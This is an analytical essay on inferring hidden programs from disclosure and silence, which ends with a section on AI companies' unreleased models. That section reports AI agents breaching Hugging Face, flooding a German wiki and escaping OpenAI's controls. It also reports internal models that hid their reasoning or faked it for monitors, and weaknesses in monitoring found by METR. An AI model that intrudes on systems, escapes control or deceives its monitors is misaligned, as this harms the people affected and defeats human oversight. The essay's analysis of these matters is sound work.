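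Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, made the first discovery. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion into part of its systems earlier that week. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and login credentials, and had concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

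Hugging Face could detect the intrusion because it had its own logs and a strong reason to examine them. It could tell from the logs what kind of attacker it was dealing with, but it could not establish who had built the attacker until the operator admitted it. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that a fuller analysis, which Hugging Face published later, dated the attack to 9–13 July. It also reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not yet released, which means that an outside company's security records had captured the activity of a model the public could not use.

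The second discovery took longer. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. Stan (2026) stresses in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that nobody had tipped them off. They found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits, beginning in May, to DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki that anyone can edit.

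Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, describe how researchers linked edits on a German wiki to OpenAI. The speed of the edits and their focus on technical test questions suggested AI agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud computers, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site.

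Some of these clues are weak, since anyone can choose an account name and thousands of organisations rent Microsoft's computers. The visits and the sudden stop are stronger evidence, because a company with no connection to the agents would have had little reason to visit an obscure wiki and no power to stop the agents.

The site's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June. So at least one outsider had noticed something odd more than two months before the researchers did, but no warning reached them.

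Seetharaman and Satter published the findings for Reuters on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Before publication, OpenAI said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. It confirmed the incident afterwards but, as Nolan notes, did not say when it had learned of it. AI companies must report some serious incidents to the European Commission, which said it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

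Within hours of the Reuters story, other people began looking for similar sites. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group of volunteers says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are only a few posts, and the group has not linked most of the sites to any company. The original researchers also added ten sites to their report.

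A handful of posts is much weaker evidence than the first 15,000 edits, which were hard to mistake for anything else. The published names and phrases help searchers find more sites, but pranksters can now copy them, so the false-alarm rate has probably risen since September. The search also covers only public pages, so the volunteers would miss any messages that agents left on password-protected ones.

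## Why institutions reveal or withhold

Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems within days, while OpenAI said nothing publicly about the German wiki until reporters had written about it. An analyst who understands an institution's incentives to speak or keep quiet can learn something from its choice. Economists worked out the basic theory around 1980, using the example of firms that know more about their products than their customers do.

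### How silence unravels

Suppose firms in a market sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its product's quality and can either prove it to buyers at no cost or say nothing. It cannot lie, perhaps because an auditor checks. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If every firm stayed silent, buyers would expect each to have the average quality, 50. Every firm above 50 would then gain by disclosing its quality. Once those firms disclose, buyers expect only 25 from a silent firm, so the firms between 25 and 50 want to disclose too.

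| Step | Quality of silent firms | What buyers expect from a silent firm | Firms that now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 to 12.5 |
| 7 | 0 to 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.6 |

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out the argument that economists call unravelling. In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable.

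Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a short proof that the process cannot stop partway. If a silent firm's price is P, only firms worth P or less would stay silent, so P must equal the average value of those firms. But that average is below P unless they are all worth exactly P, which can happen only if P is the lowest value any firm has.

This argument assumes that proof takes no effort or money to provide, that everybody knows the silent party has it, that the audience is suitably sceptical, and that good news is always worth telling. These assumptions often fail for secret programs, so analysts cannot assume the worst about every government that refuses to open a site.

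### When disclosure has a price

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model. A firm now speaks only if its quality, minus the cost, is at least what buyers expect from a silent firm. The firm that is just indifferent sets the threshold:

**threshold − cost = average quality of firms below the threshold**

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average quality of firms below the disclosure threshold is half the threshold. A firm at the threshold gains the other half by disclosing, so it breaks even when the threshold is twice the cost of disclosure. If disclosure costs 10, firms above 20 disclose and buyers expect an average quality of 10 from the rest. If it costs 50 or more, no firm discloses and buyers learn nothing from a firm's silence.

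When disclosure harms an institution, it is often because rivals learn something useful. This also matters to AI companies deciding what to publish about unreleased models. The harm can differ from one institution to another. Smith describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news also prompts someone else to harm the firm, for example by entering its market. Some firms then disclose only middling results, and the firms that stay silent include the best as well as the worst.

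That is closer to a weapons laboratory's position than Milgrom's salesman is. IBM and the NSA kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis because it was valuable, so an analyst who took their silence as a sign of poor work would have been wrong.

A disclosure cost does not always lead to silence, however. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that unravelling can survive such a cost if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. An ordinary firm would then disclose despite the cost, because silence would make it look like a possible disaster. In the paper's model, the cost varies between firms and only the firm knows its own. This helps to explain why managers so often publish disappointing forecasts, which they should never do if every firm faced the same fixed cost. The cost can even be negative if a firm expects a penalty for staying quiet. So an institution that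 volunteers bad news is not necessarily hiding something worse.

### When the silent party may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent party may have no evidence to disclose, and may be unable to prove that it has none. A party with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no evidence.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each party has a 50% chance of holding evidence of its own quality. Call the chance of holding evidence *q* and the disclosure threshold *T*. Parties without evidence have an average quality of ½, and those hiding evidence have an average of *T*/2. A party exactly at the threshold must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so:

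**T = [(1 − q) × ½ + q × T × T/2] / [(1 − q) + q × T]**

When *q* is ½, this simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and the threshold is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Of 1,000 parties, 500 have no evidence, 293 have good enough evidence to disclose, and 207 hide theirs. The audience sees 707 silent parties, whose average quality is 0.41. It would expect 0.5 if it treated them as average, and 0 if it assumed the worst, as in full unravelling.

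The same equation gives a simple formula for the share of silent parties that are hiding something, which is 1 − √(1 − q).

| Chance of holding evidence | Quality above which parties disclose | Share of silent parties hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) states the general rule behind these figures: for any fixed threshold, silence looks worse as the chance that the silent party is informed rises. An analyst can therefore learn more from a refusal by first finding out what the party must know. The owner of a data centre certainly knows how much electricity the site uses but may not know what a tenant's computers are calculating, so the owner's silence about the calculations is much less revealing.

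Dye's model also applies to a government accused of a secret program it does not have. The government can open the suspect building, but it has no document proving that there isn't another one elsewhere. Some innocent governments will therefore fail to clear themselves, and more will fail when the accusation is vague.

### Do people read silence correctly?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to show it to a receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of a half. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the true number.

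In theory, senders should show everything except a 1, so receivers should guess 1 whenever they see nothing. In practice, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2, so the hidden numbers average 1.5, but receivers guess 2. A sender with a 1 then gains a point by hiding it, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they hid depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average.

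Receivers were too trusting when they did not repeatedly learn the right answer afterwards. Analysts of secret programs are usually in that position, since they may wait decades to find out what a silent government was hiding. But the experiment removed most innocent reasons for silence, because every sender had a number and could show it for free. It therefore does not establish whether people are too trusting of a ministry that refuses to comment. Earl Warren's testimony shows that people can also be far too suspicious.

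*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) treats silence outside such a simple game as a sign that a speaker's motives conflict. The speaker wants an audience to believe something but is reluctant to lie, and so says nothing. The paper's model is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, that accounts for four things about the speaker: how much they know, which answer they want to give, how strongly they want to give it, and how much pressure they are under to be accurate.

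An invented example shows how it works. A minister would like to deny that a secret program exists. There is an 80% chance that he knows the truth, an 80% chance that he cares more about the denial than about honesty for its own sake, and a 50% chance that he faces serious trouble if he is caught lying. Under the model's rules, these give the following chances:

| Minister's response | If the program exists | If it does not | Likelihood ratio |
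|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 44% | 12% | 3.7 |
| Denies it | 40% | 88% | 0.45 |
| Admits it | 16% | 0% | No limit |

If the program had a 10% prior probability of existing, the minister's silence would raise that probability to 29%, and a denial would lower it to about 5%. If he had only a 20% chance of knowing the truth, his silence would raise the probability to about 11%, because ignorance would be the more likely reason for it.

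To test the model, Young and colleagues gave 325 people eight short conversations about a politician who ignored a question on tax reforms. They varied the politician's seniority, the answer the politician would have liked to give, and whether the question was asked in the street or in a parliament where lying was illegal. The model's predictions, which used assumptions from a separate group of 49 people, accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers. This result is less impressive than it sounds because there were only eight averages to predict.

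The model did worse in an experiment on office misconduct. Participants read that Keith said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had done something wrong. Under the model, if Keith was Carl's enemy, his silence should have been the strongest evidence of Carl's innocence when the two worked together every day and the question came at an official inquiry. Instead, participants were more convinced of Carl's innocence when Keith hardly saw him at work, or when the question came at a party. The researchers suspect that people assumed Keith was being loyal to a colleague, but had not found a version of the model that explained the results.

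Secrecy rules make a much bigger difference than office loyalty. If there is a 90% chance that some rule forbids the minister to answer whatever the truth is, the ratio for his silence drops from 3.7 to about 1.04. Governments adopt such rules so that outsiders learn little from a refusal to answer. In the 1970s the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine, and American agencies have used the same formula ever since. The formula works only if an agency also uses it when it has nothing to hide, because otherwise reporters will soon notice that officials deny the false rumours and refuse to comment on the true ones.

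### Revealing a weapon without losing it

Unlike a firm in the unravelling model, which wants buyers to think well of its product, a state with a secret weapon wants rivals to fear the weapon but may need to keep them from learning how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country. The machine would work, but it deters nobody because the Soviets haven't told the Americans about it.

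Green and Long study weapons that may stop working once a rival knows about them, such as a jammer that exploits a fixable fault in the rival's missiles. Telling the rival about the weapon does little to convince it, because a state without the weapon could make the same claim. A demonstration would be convincing, but might give the rival enough information to fix the fault.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) presents a theory of how states behave in long peacetime rivalries. It suggests that governments deciding whether to reveal a capability consider how easily they could replace it and how well the rival could counter it. States have most reason to conceal a capability that is irreplaceable and that the rival could easily counter, and most reason to reveal one they could replace, especially if the rival is slow to adapt.

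According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a system called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington had good reason to keep it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Washington released intercepted Soviet radio messages that exposed Soviet lies about the incident. It had less to lose from this disclosure because other sources could provide similar information and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

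The United States was much more secretive about how well it could track Soviet missile submarines than about its intention to hunt them. It tracked them very well in the 1960s and feared that the Soviets would make them quieter if they found out. The Soviets did adapt after a spy ring told them, and the Americans took years to recover some of the ability they had lost. Official statements could not show how well the United States could find the submarines, but the Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from such statements that it meant to hunt them.

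A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States managed this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. It let the Soviets learn that the aircraft worked but fed them false technical details, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach generally, and adds that extreme secrecy can make a weapon less effective because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions.

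These cases fit the theory but, like Grimes's leaked conspiracies, they include only secrets that came out. The evidence for CANOPY WING and the stealth deception is also thin, as Green and Long acknowledge by calling parts of it "alleged".

Revealing a weapon may help other countries copy it as well as counter it, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues debate in *Correspondence* (2020). The United States faced this problem when it published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project, five days after bombing Hiroshima. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons for the decision. Officials thought a democratic public ought to know about the bomb and that the Soviets would soon learn most of the report's contents anyway. They also wanted to make clear what former employees could and could not discuss. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, feared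 that uncontrolled leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems to solve, and the methods it left out gave them a hint about what probably would not work. Groves thought the detailed engineering was the real secret, but the historian Michael Gordin thinks that critics who worried about revealing the general outline were more right than Groves. Knowing which route has succeeded saves a rival from spending years on the others.

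### Israel's nuclear opacity

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, though nearly every foreign government believes it does. It usually says that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, but does not define "introduce".

Israel's policy of not acknowledging its nuclear weapons became firm in September 1969, when Prime Minister Golda Meir met privately with President Richard Nixon. No record of the conversation is public. Historians infer from related American documents that Israel agreed not to test or announce a weapon, and that the United States stopped pressing Israel to give up the program.

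Opacity about its nuclear weapons gives Israel most of the deterrence it could get from announcing them, because its rivals already believe they exist. It also puts less pressure on Arab governments to start programs of their own, and it spares Washington from having to defend an openly nuclear ally while telling other countries not to build bombs. But opacity also prevents Israel from explaining clearly when it might use the weapons, and Israelis from debating them properly.

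In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and a detailed account to the Sunday Times in London. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. A state has little reason to abduct and prosecute someone who has made everything up, so the prosecution supported his story. The government still confirmed nothing about its nuclear weapons.

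Israel has given the same answer for so long that it no longer provides evidence either way. Analysts have to rely on other evidence, such as Vanunu's photographs. A state can also keep quiet in public while telling selected governments. In the 1980s, South Africa planned to reveal its bombs privately to Western powers if it faced a serious military threat, hoping they would intervene, and to go public only if that failed.

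### Governments that know and say nothing

A government that detects someone else's program has to choose, like the program's operator, whether to reveal or withhold what it knows. Its detection method is also a secret capability, and a rival that learns of it may be able to defeat it.

An institution that wants to reveal what it knows without exposing its source can sometimes find other evidence that it is willing to show. In 1949 British and American codebreakers identified Klaus Fuchs, who had spied at Los Alamos, from decoded Soviet messages. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, his British interrogator told Fuchs that the security service was certain he had been spying, but did not say how it knew. Fuchs confessed after several interviews. The authorities could then use his confession in public without mentioning the codebreaking, which remained officially secret until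 1995. People who followed the case in 1950 therefore learned what Fuchs had done but were misled about how he had been found out.

If governments credit a confession or a lucky tip for what they learned from an intercept, the public record will make confessions and tips look more productive than they are. This can mislead analysts who use past discoveries to judge detection channels.

A detector may also stay quiet to avoid having to act. From 1985, American law allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Pakistan was then the main route for American weapons to Afghans fighting the Soviet army. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush made the certification every year through 1989, although American officials had strong evidence of a weapons program. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and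 Bush refused to certify in October 1990.

The timing suggests that politics affected the official finding but does not prove it. Pakistan's program was also advancing, and the legal test was only whether it "possessed" a device, so a president could plausibly certify a country that had all the parts but had not assembled them. Still, a government's failure to make a finding is weak evidence of innocence when that finding would trigger a penalty the government does not want to impose.

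The US government also kept quiet about al Kibar for fear of provoking Syria, so for months outsiders could not tell whether the reports about the site were well supported or only rumour.

### Reasons to exaggerate

The public record can overstate a program as well as leave too much out. Some institutions want outsiders to believe they have more than they do, and an inaccessible system helps them because nobody can check it.

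Deterrence is one motive for appearing stronger than one is. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when he had only a handful that could reach the United States. Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons before 2003 may also have been meant to deter Iran. Hardware can also give the wrong impression even when no one makes a claim about it. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck, whereas American ships kept better missiles out of sight inside the hull.

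A state may also exaggerate to make a rival waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures meant to make competitors spend on defences against a capability they only partly understand. If the tactic works, other observers may mistake the rival's spending for independent confirmation that the threat is real.

Prestige can also lead a government to announce a success it has not had. In March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a secret laboratory on Huemul Island. He had relied on Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist who would not let others examine his work properly. Argentine physicists inspected it in 1952 and found no fusion. Perón seems to have believed the claim, so the exaggeration came from inside the program. The announcement also prompted the American physicist Lyman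 Spitzer to think about how fusion might be done, and he soon started a program at Princeton.

Some companies exaggerate to raise money. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping start-up called Nate, with defrauding investors by telling them that its app used AI to complete purchases. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders by hand. Prosecutors say he restricted access to the automation figures and told employees that they were trade secrets. If so, he used the claim of trade secrecy to hide that the company lacked the technology.

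The organisations that watch for programs can have a financial motive too. While Khrushchev was boasting about Soviet missiles, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy did. Its estimates may still have been honest, but the boasts made them easier to believe, so the two were less independent than they looked.

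A boast is weaker evidence the more often a bluffer would make it. If 90% of states with a weapon would hint at it and 30% of those without one would do the same, a hint has a likelihood ratio of 3. A successful test observed by foreign instruments has a far higher ratio, because a bluffer can't stage one. A vague claim deserves less weight when the state could easily prove it but doesn't than when proving it would mean losing the capability.

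### Correcting for incentives

An analyst can rarely measure these incentives, but can usually tell which way they push.

| Incentive | Effect on the public record | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hide poor results | Too favourable | Find out whether the party must have the evidence. If so, and disclosure is cheap, assume that silence means bad news |
| Keep an advantage from rivals | Leaves out some of the strongest programs | Do not treat silence as weakness |
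| Follow a fixed rule of refusing comment | Silence is uninformative | Use a likelihood ratio near 1 and look to other channels |
| Avoid domestic scrutiny | Understates size, cost and problems | Look for records made for other purposes, such as permits and court files |
| Protect a source or method of detection | Understates what governments know and may misstate how they learned it | Lower the chance that a known program would become public |
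| Avoid having to act | Official findings lean towards "no program" | Check what a positive finding would oblige the government to do |
| Deter a rival or make it overspend | Overstates capability | Ask how often a bluffer would make the same claim, and look for tests |
| Win funding or prestige | Overstates progress, or a rival's strength | Look for results that outsiders have reproduced, and for estimates from people who do not benefit |

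## What AI companies disclose about unreleased models

AI companies use some models on their own computers before selling them, and never release others. Researchers call this *internal deployment*. Most of these models are inaccessible rather than concealed, because the companies usually admit that they exist.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased model that the company called Model 2. As of 15 July, the date the report describes, Anthropic rated Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, which it had announced in June. SiliconANGLE covered the model on 14 August in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outsiders therefore learned of Model 2 about a month after 15 July, and Anthropic's staff may have been using it for longer than that.

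### Where the information comes from

Company reports give the most detail. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial report, assessed the models the company was selling that summer. By August 2026, a later Anthropic report also described how the company reviews a model before deploying it internally and monitors how staff use it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed both reports. For its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

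Research results can also reveal an unreleased model. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce the proof.

Incidents reveal information that a company did not plan to publish. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders may learn of such incidents late. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who criticize the whole industry, complain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents began escaping OpenAI's controls in May but the company did not begin to explain until late July.

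Employees also speak out, sometimes together. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found some support for the letter's claim that companies were close to fully automating this research, but noted that the letter gave no specific evidence. The number of signatures shows how widespread the belief is among staff, but many of them may have been relying on the same internal results.

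### Which statements are hard to fake

AI companies tend to publish impressive results and keep quiet about how they got them. A company that needs billions of dollars has to persuade investors that its next model will be better than the current one. Customers want to know what they will be able to buy, and good researchers want to work where the best models are. But details may help rivals catch up, and they show thieves what is worth stealing. A candid account of an accident may become evidence in a lawsuit, and a warning about a dangerous ability may bring regulation.

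A mathematical proof is almost impossible to fake because other people can check it. The Riemann proof is therefore excellent evidence that Anthropic had a model that could help prove a very hard theorem. It is much weaker evidence about the model's other abilities, and it does not show how many attempts failed first. Anthropic may also have had a stronger model that it did not mention.

A company gives up much less by saying that its model is dangerously powerful. Such a warning seems to go against the company's interest because it invites regulation, but it also suggests to investors that the company is ahead. A company with a mediocre model might therefore be glad if people believed the model was dangerous.

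Delays are more convincing because they lose the company money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has listed costly decisions that he says the company made for safety, including a delay to Mythos and strict filters on biological questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations compelled the company to make several of these decisions. Outsiders also cannot tell when a delayed model would otherwise have been ready.

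Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and has since listed on the Nasdaq. A false statement to investors can lead to prosecution, so a share filing should be more reliable than an interview. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #192* that the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. But lawyers list every risk they can think of in these filings, so a warning is weak evidence that anybody expects the event.

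### METR's review of the risk report

In its August report, Anthropic concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report.

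Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

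The reviewers were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, so their agreement that the risk was low is less reassuring. Suppose they would agree 95% of the time if the risk was low and 60% of the time if it was high. Their agreement then multiplies the odds of a high risk by 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. A reader who initially put the probability of a high risk at 10% should lower it to about 7%.

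Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. A veto does the most damage when outsiders don't know a review is under way, because they won't notice if the company suppresses it. Even if a company never uses its veto, reviewers who know about it may write more gently.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. Akinai (2026) reports for a Japanese news site that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

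### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR used deeper access for a second study, on how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

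Anthropic also supplied test scores for unreleased models and the dates when staff got access to them. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the models. METR checked Anthropic's records and reasoning, so an error in the company's test scores could have affected METR's results.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many tests:

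| Analysis of the index since October 2025 | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies', in which case the lower figure is misleading. IFP reports that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speed-up. People who relied on that testing would have had little reason to suspect what METR found.

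METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if that estimate were right, the company would not develop models 12 times faster. If half the work became 12 times faster and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, did not speed up, the whole process would be about 1.8 times faster (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

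The study also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have given readers a more accurate idea.

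Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public report had put them below it. According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic did disclose that it was less sure than before, partly because its models had begun to max out its most concrete tests.

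METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a description of what sped up Anthropic's research could also speed up a rival's, but the same reason could be used to remove something embarrassing. METR kept the right to disclose when a redaction affected its findings, so readers at least know where relevant evidence is missing.

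METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this is a bigger problem for AI than for an ordinary audit, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could mark true or false. Two competent evaluators could read the same private evidence and disagree, and the public would have no way to choose between them.

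### What employees told Axios

Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to keep future models internal, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

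The article includes no internal documents, test scores or model names. It gives no measure of how much stronger the models are, and a reader cannot tell which sources had worked with them and which had heard about them from colleagues. "Many employees" could also mean a small share of either company. Worried people have more reason to call a reporter, so the sources are unlikely to be typical.

The number of sources adds less evidence than it seems to, because several sources may be repeating the same account. Two dozen independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of only 2, would together multiply the odds by almost 17 million. If the two dozen people were passing on four separate accounts, their reports would multiply the odds by 16.

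Still, other evidence supports parts of the story. The Riemann proof and the Hugging Face break-in both involved unreleased models, which makes it plausible that the companies had models stronger than their products. The claim that these models are nearly impossible to control has less support, because judging it depends on tests that outsiders have not seen.

In the replies Axios quotes, the companies did not deny that such models existed. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

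### Could a company keep a rapid acceleration secret?

The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field.

An AI company might have several motives for keeping its best models secret. If the models were mainly doing research, the company would care less about selling them. Secrecy might also stop rivals from racing harder, make theft less likely and avoid a public panic that led the government to step in. If the government was already involved, it might want the work kept secret for military reasons.

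Private investors have funded projects as expensive as a hidden AI program might be, although they like products with millions of users. The essay's rough cost estimates run from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. The privately funded Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in current money, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025. The essay also lists a 2013 Verizon bond sale at $3 billion, but the sale raised $49 billion, which is within the main range too. A company could keep earning money from weaker models as well. Raising money on the stock market would make secrecy harder, because a listed company must report regularly to its shareholders and cannot legally mislead them.

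The argument's most original point is that if AI systems did most of the research, far fewer people would need to know about it, and software is easier to supervise than people are. If spies appeared at the Los Alamos rate of about one per thousand people per year, a secret shared by 2,000 people would have a 63% chance of getting out within six months, compared with 2.5% for a secret shared by 50.

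However, AI employees may be much more talkative than wartime physicists. If ten of the Axios sources were employees, out of a combined staff of 10,000, that one article would involve as many leakers per employee as a year of spying at Los Alamos. At ten times the Los Alamos rate, the secret shared by 50 people would have a 22% chance of getting out within six months.

The essay considers other objections. Huge data centres are hard to hide, but a company would build most of them before the acceleration began, and they look the same whether they serve customers or run internal research. Outsiders might notice that a company had far more computing power than its products needed, but only if they knew how much each product used. Foreign spies might find out anyway, which would give a government less reason to keep the secret from its own citizens. Companies might also need customers' conversations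 to train better models.

One reader of the essay objected that an explosion seemed to require a sudden jump in ability, whereas AI has improved fairly steadily. The author answered that progress could be steady inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If a company releases a model every six months and its research starts to move twice as fast, each release will be twice as big a step. The same reader thought that competition from cheap, slightly worse models would reduce what a company could gain by racing ahead. The author replied that there was already plenty of competition and investors were still pouring money in.

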